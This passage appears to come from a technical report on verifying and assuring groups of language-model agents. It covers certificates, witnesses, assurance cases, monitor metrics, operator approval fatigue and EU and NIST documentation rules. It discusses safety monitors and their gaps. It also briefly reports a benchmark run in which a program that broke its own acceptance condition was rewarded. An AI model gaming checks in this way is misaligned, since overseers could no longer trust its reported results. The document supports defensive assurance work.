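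Spera's certificate for the near-miss frontier, the list of single capabilities that an agent could safely add, is too weak. It consists of one rule with exactly one precondition missing. For example, suppose an agent has "open records", "pass text on" and "send outside". Rule 2 lacks only "take text in", and its effect, "loaded Mailer", isn't forbidden, so the addition appears safe. But once the agent has "take text in", rule 2 fires, then rule 3, and a record leaks. The auditor needs the closure of the enlarged set to certify that an addition is safe.

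### Witnesses from software verification

Software verification has had exchange formats for such evidence for years. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) distinguishes violation witnesses, which describe a path that breaks the property, from correctness witnesses, which document a proof, usually by listing invariants (statements that stay true throughout every run). In the newer file format, a violation witness is a sequence of waypoints, each with a place in the source code and a condition that holds there. In an example from *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), the witness indicates that if n is 1 and x is 0 just before line 6, the program breaks its specification at line 10.

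A concrete violation is easy to recheck because another tool can run it. A proof takes more care. The pass in the company's record contains the invariant that the Mailer is always in "empty" or "holding private". To validate it, a tool confirms three things:

- The starting state satisfies the invariant.
- No step leads from a state that satisfies it to one that doesn't.
- No state that satisfies it has the label "leaked".

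In the joint system, this means checking four states and nine steps. The simpler statement "the Mailer is never in 'leaked'" is also true, but it would fail the second test because the state "holding public" satisfies it and "send" leads from that state to "leaked". The Mailer never reaches "holding public" in this office, but the statement doesn't give the validator that information. A useful witness therefore has to contain an inductive invariant, which passes the test at every step.

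When a proof comes from separate checks, the witness must also include the contracts that connect them. *Correctness Witnesses with Function Contracts* (2025) reports that version 2.0 of the standard format could hold only invariants, and adds contracts for individual functions. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025) describes a format that includes contracts from the start, as well as ranking functions, which show that a loop must end. For the office, the contract would be "nobody ever hands over a record as public", with one invariant for each agent.

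Verifiers contain bugs like any other program, so independent validation is useful, but it has been scarce. *Correctness Witness Validation by Abstract Interpretation* (2023) reports that all the validators for correctness witnesses in the 2023 software verification competition used model checking, and that the organizer called the shortage of validators a "remarkable gap". Validation works best when the second tool takes a different approach from the first. In *Correctness Witnesses for Concurrent Programs* (2024), which covers the kind of program most similar to agents running side by side, one analyser, Goblint, wrote the witnesses and another, GemCutter, checked them.

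Probabilities can have certificates too. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a probabilistic monitor, that an open record reaches the Mailer's memory with probability 0.05 and then leaks with probability 0.40. The certificate gives each state an upper bound on its probability of a leak:

| State | Claimed bound | Recalculated from the next states |
|---|---|---|
| record open | 0.02 | 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.02 |
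| record in the Mailer's memory | 0.40 | 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.40 |
| leaked | 1 | 1 |
| finished safely | 0 | 0 |

If no recalculated value is higher than the claimed one, all the bounds are correct, and the auditor never has to solve the equations. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) describes certificates of this kind for models that also contain open choices. The paper also adds them to the model checker Storm, presents a checker proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and uses it to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark set. The Farkas certificate, an alternative explained in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), covers only the starting state and one fixed bound, which is enough for a requirement such as "at most 1%".

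For the drones, such a certificate would confirm that the 0.3% figure follows from the model, but not that the other drones behave as the model describes.

### Records of what language-model agents did

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies the idea to finished runs of language-model agents. Six language-model roles extract claims from a run, turn them into checks and review the evidence, and ordinary code combines the results into a verdict with supporting files. On 445 runs from a benchmark of terminal tasks, these verdicts agreed with the official scores more often than those of the best method that used only a language model as judge. In one case the benchmark had rewarded a program that broke its own written acceptance condition, and the system saved a counterexample that anyone could execute. However, each verdict covers only one run, and a language model may fail to extract the claim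 that matters.

Even perfect rechecking cannot show that the specifications themselves are right, and *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) reports this limit unusually well. The paper presents a set of tests for how messages affect the safety of language-model agents. A second, separately written evaluator agreed with the first in all 1,200 reference cases, and the checks rejected all 2,000 deliberately altered records. The paper states that these results show only consistency with the written specifications. No people had confirmed that the rules meant what they should or that the scenarios were realistic.

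### Assurance cases

An assurance case connects a result to a decision. It states a claim, such as "this system is acceptably safe for this use", and gives an argument linking the evidence to the claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, also records defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. Developers answer a defeater by adding claims and evidence to the case.

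In a case for a group of agents, composition should be a claim of its own. If it isn't, a reader may see two passes and assume the rest. The company's case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Reader never hands over a record as public | search of the Reader's model | a code path that skips the mark |
| 2. The Mailer never leaks a record if nobody hands one over as public | search of the Mailer's model | a second email tool that ignores marks |
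| 3. Claims 1 and 2 rule out a leak by the two together | the basic assume-guarantee rule | another agent that can also hand items to the Mailer |
| 4. The models include every way in which customer data can move | tests with disguised records | an address copied into an ordinary note |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the assembled system instead of its components, over many rounds of interaction, because some failures take time to build up. This is good advice for claim 4, for which no proof is available, but too sweeping for claim 3, which has been proved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise asks deployers to test for behaviour that emerges between agents, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) recommends that regulators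 require disclosure of how agents are connected. Claim 3 already requires that information, because an undocumented connection would defeat it.

Published guidance on assuring whole groups exists, at least for robots. *AERoS* (2023) sets out a six-stage assurance process for swarms, whose behaviour emerges from many local interactions. The stages run from defining the scope and safety requirements, through data and modelling, to verification and deployment. The worked example is a swarm of robots that runs a public cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 visitors. The process assures the swarm's behaviour directly, so it avoids having to infer that behaviour from checks on single robots, but it also loses the reduction in work that separate checks allow.

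For AI systems more generally, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a reusable template that lists formal methods and empirical tests as separate types of evidence. Separating them would keep claims 3 and 4 from looking equally certain.

### How certain the published findings are

An assurance case often cites published results, which also vary in quality. Dantas and colleagues graded the nine main claims in their survey with GRADE, a system from medicine. Each claim started at "high" and dropped one level for each of four problems it had: weaknesses in the study, conflicting results, a test setting unlike real use, and too little data. Two claims ended at "moderate" and seven at "very low", the lowest grade, meaning the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one.

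The two better-supported claims are that no language-model agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and that over 90% of translations into LTL are well formed. Neither shows that any method of verification or enforcement works, and none of the nine claims is about a group of agents. The grades are generous. GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low", and Dantas and colleagues suggest that stricter readers lower each of their ratings by one level.

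A grade doesn't correct a badly worded claim. One of the nine claims is "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the safe success rate, the share of tasks completed safely. Its grade of "very low" suggests that the number is uncertain, but the claim gets the direction wrong, because adding a verifier never lowered SSR in the verifier-tax experiment behind it.

### Three figures instead of one

Dantas and colleagues also propose that every evaluation report three figures separately:

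- coverage, the share of the required safety properties that the system's rule language can express;
- the safe success rate;
- the delay that the checks add.

One system is better than another only if it is at least as good on all three and strictly better on one. Take three invented monitors:

| Monitor | Coverage | Safe success rate | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 200 ms |
| B | 70% | 80% | 50 ms |
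| C | 70% | 60% | 300 ms |

C is worse than both A and B, but neither A nor B beats the other. To choose, a company sets a minimum coverage and a maximum delay, then takes the monitor with the highest safe success rate among those that meet both limits. It would choose A if it required at least 80% coverage and a delay of at most 250 ms, and B if 60% coverage were enough.

No study in the survey reports all three figures consistently on the same tasks. Only one of the six enforcement systems that Dantas and colleagues compared has a delay reported in milliseconds. Coverage has the same weakness as the drones' 88.9%, because it counts every property equally. A monitor with 90% coverage might be unable to express the rule about customer records, so the report should name the properties that the monitor can't express.

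### Explaining what a group does

Besides a verdict, people may need a description of how a group normally behaves. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) developed such summaries in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, for teams of trained agents that each act on what they can see locally. A program uses recorded runs to work out which agents did each task and which tasks had to come first. It can then answer questions such as "When do agents 2 and 4 do task C?" The answer separates what must happen first from what may have to happen first, because the order of some tasks is unclear when agents act independently.

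They tested this in two user studies. Each participant used both the new method and a baseline adapted from single-agent methods, in an order that varied between participants.

| | Summaries | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 21 |
| Questions per method | 6 | 6 |
| Performance | 4.25 correct with the new method, 3.1 with the baseline | significantly better for "when", "why not" and "what next" |
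| Effect size (Cohen's d) | 0.96 | 2.16, 2.96 and 2.69 |
| Ratings | higher on 1 of 7 scales | higher on all 7 scales |

In the first study, people understood more with the new summaries but rated them hardly any higher. Asking readers whether they like a report is therefore a poor way to find out whether they understand it, and testing them with questions is better.

The participants came from university mailing lists and were in their early to mid-twenties on average, so the results may not carry over to experienced operators. The method also has trouble with loosely coordinated teams. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, one explanation contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones. The explanations come from simulated runs, so "may" covers only what happened in those runs. An operator who reads "task B may be needed" could easily take it for a guarantee that nothing else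 is needed.

### What each reader needs

The full record is the common source, but few people need all of it.

| Reader | Decision | What to show first |
|---|---|---|
| engineer | what to repair | the complete counterexample, the model and the tool version |
| operator | whether to approve a permission change | one concrete action that the change would newly allow, and whether the joint result still holds |
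| auditor | whether to trust the verdict | the certificate, the assumptions and who checked them |
| customer | whether to share data, or how to complain | what the company protects, what it doesn't, and whom to contact |

Operators have the least time. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 ask people to approve actions during a run. A single coding task can produce dozens of these requests, and users start to click through them. An "always allow" button reduces the interruptions but widens the agent's permissions, and nothing narrows them later.

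Comparing permission policies reduces the number of requests sent to the operator, because a change that only narrows permissions usually needs no request. Changes that remove an alarm or another safeguard should still go to a person, even if they only narrow permissions. For an expansion, the operator could see a short message such as "The Mailer could now write to carol@example.com. Nobody has rechecked whether customer records stay inside the company." The second sentence gives the operator a reason to refuse.

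Customers need to know the assumptions as much as auditors do, and they need them explained in ordinary language. "Our agents can't email your file, but they might copy your address into a note" is more useful to them than "formally verified".

### What the EU and NIST ask for

The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Under Annex IV, as adopted in 2024, the documentation must include the system's purpose and version, its architecture, its foreseeable risks, the arrangements for human oversight, and signed and dated test reports. It must also describe how the system interacts with other AI systems, where that applies. This last requirement would cover the connection between the Reader and the Mailer, but the annex doesn't require a separate result about what the two could do together.

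The duty also won't apply to most high-risk uses until 2 December 2027. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the date from August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date applies to the Act's documentation rules. The high-risk list includes uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so two agents that only answer customers' email would probably fall outside it.

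The US standards agency NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, which federal agencies have had to call "super intelligence" since an executive order in September 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned use cases, including multi-agent systems, but so far only the outline for predictive AI is available. In a separate NIST series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covers agents' identity, authentication and authorization. These matter for the agents-and-versions entry of a record, because a result is useless if nobody can tell which agent is running.

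NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) comes closer to covering groups of agents. Its definition of an agent system includes several sub-agents with software that coordinates them, and its definition of an incident covers actions by one or more agents. Its practices for developers include keeping and analysing evidence after an incident, notifying the government, and verifying containment before restarting the agents. The practices are voluntary and apply mainly to training and evaluation. A company that wants its documentation to include the coalition and the composition step therefore has to add them itself.
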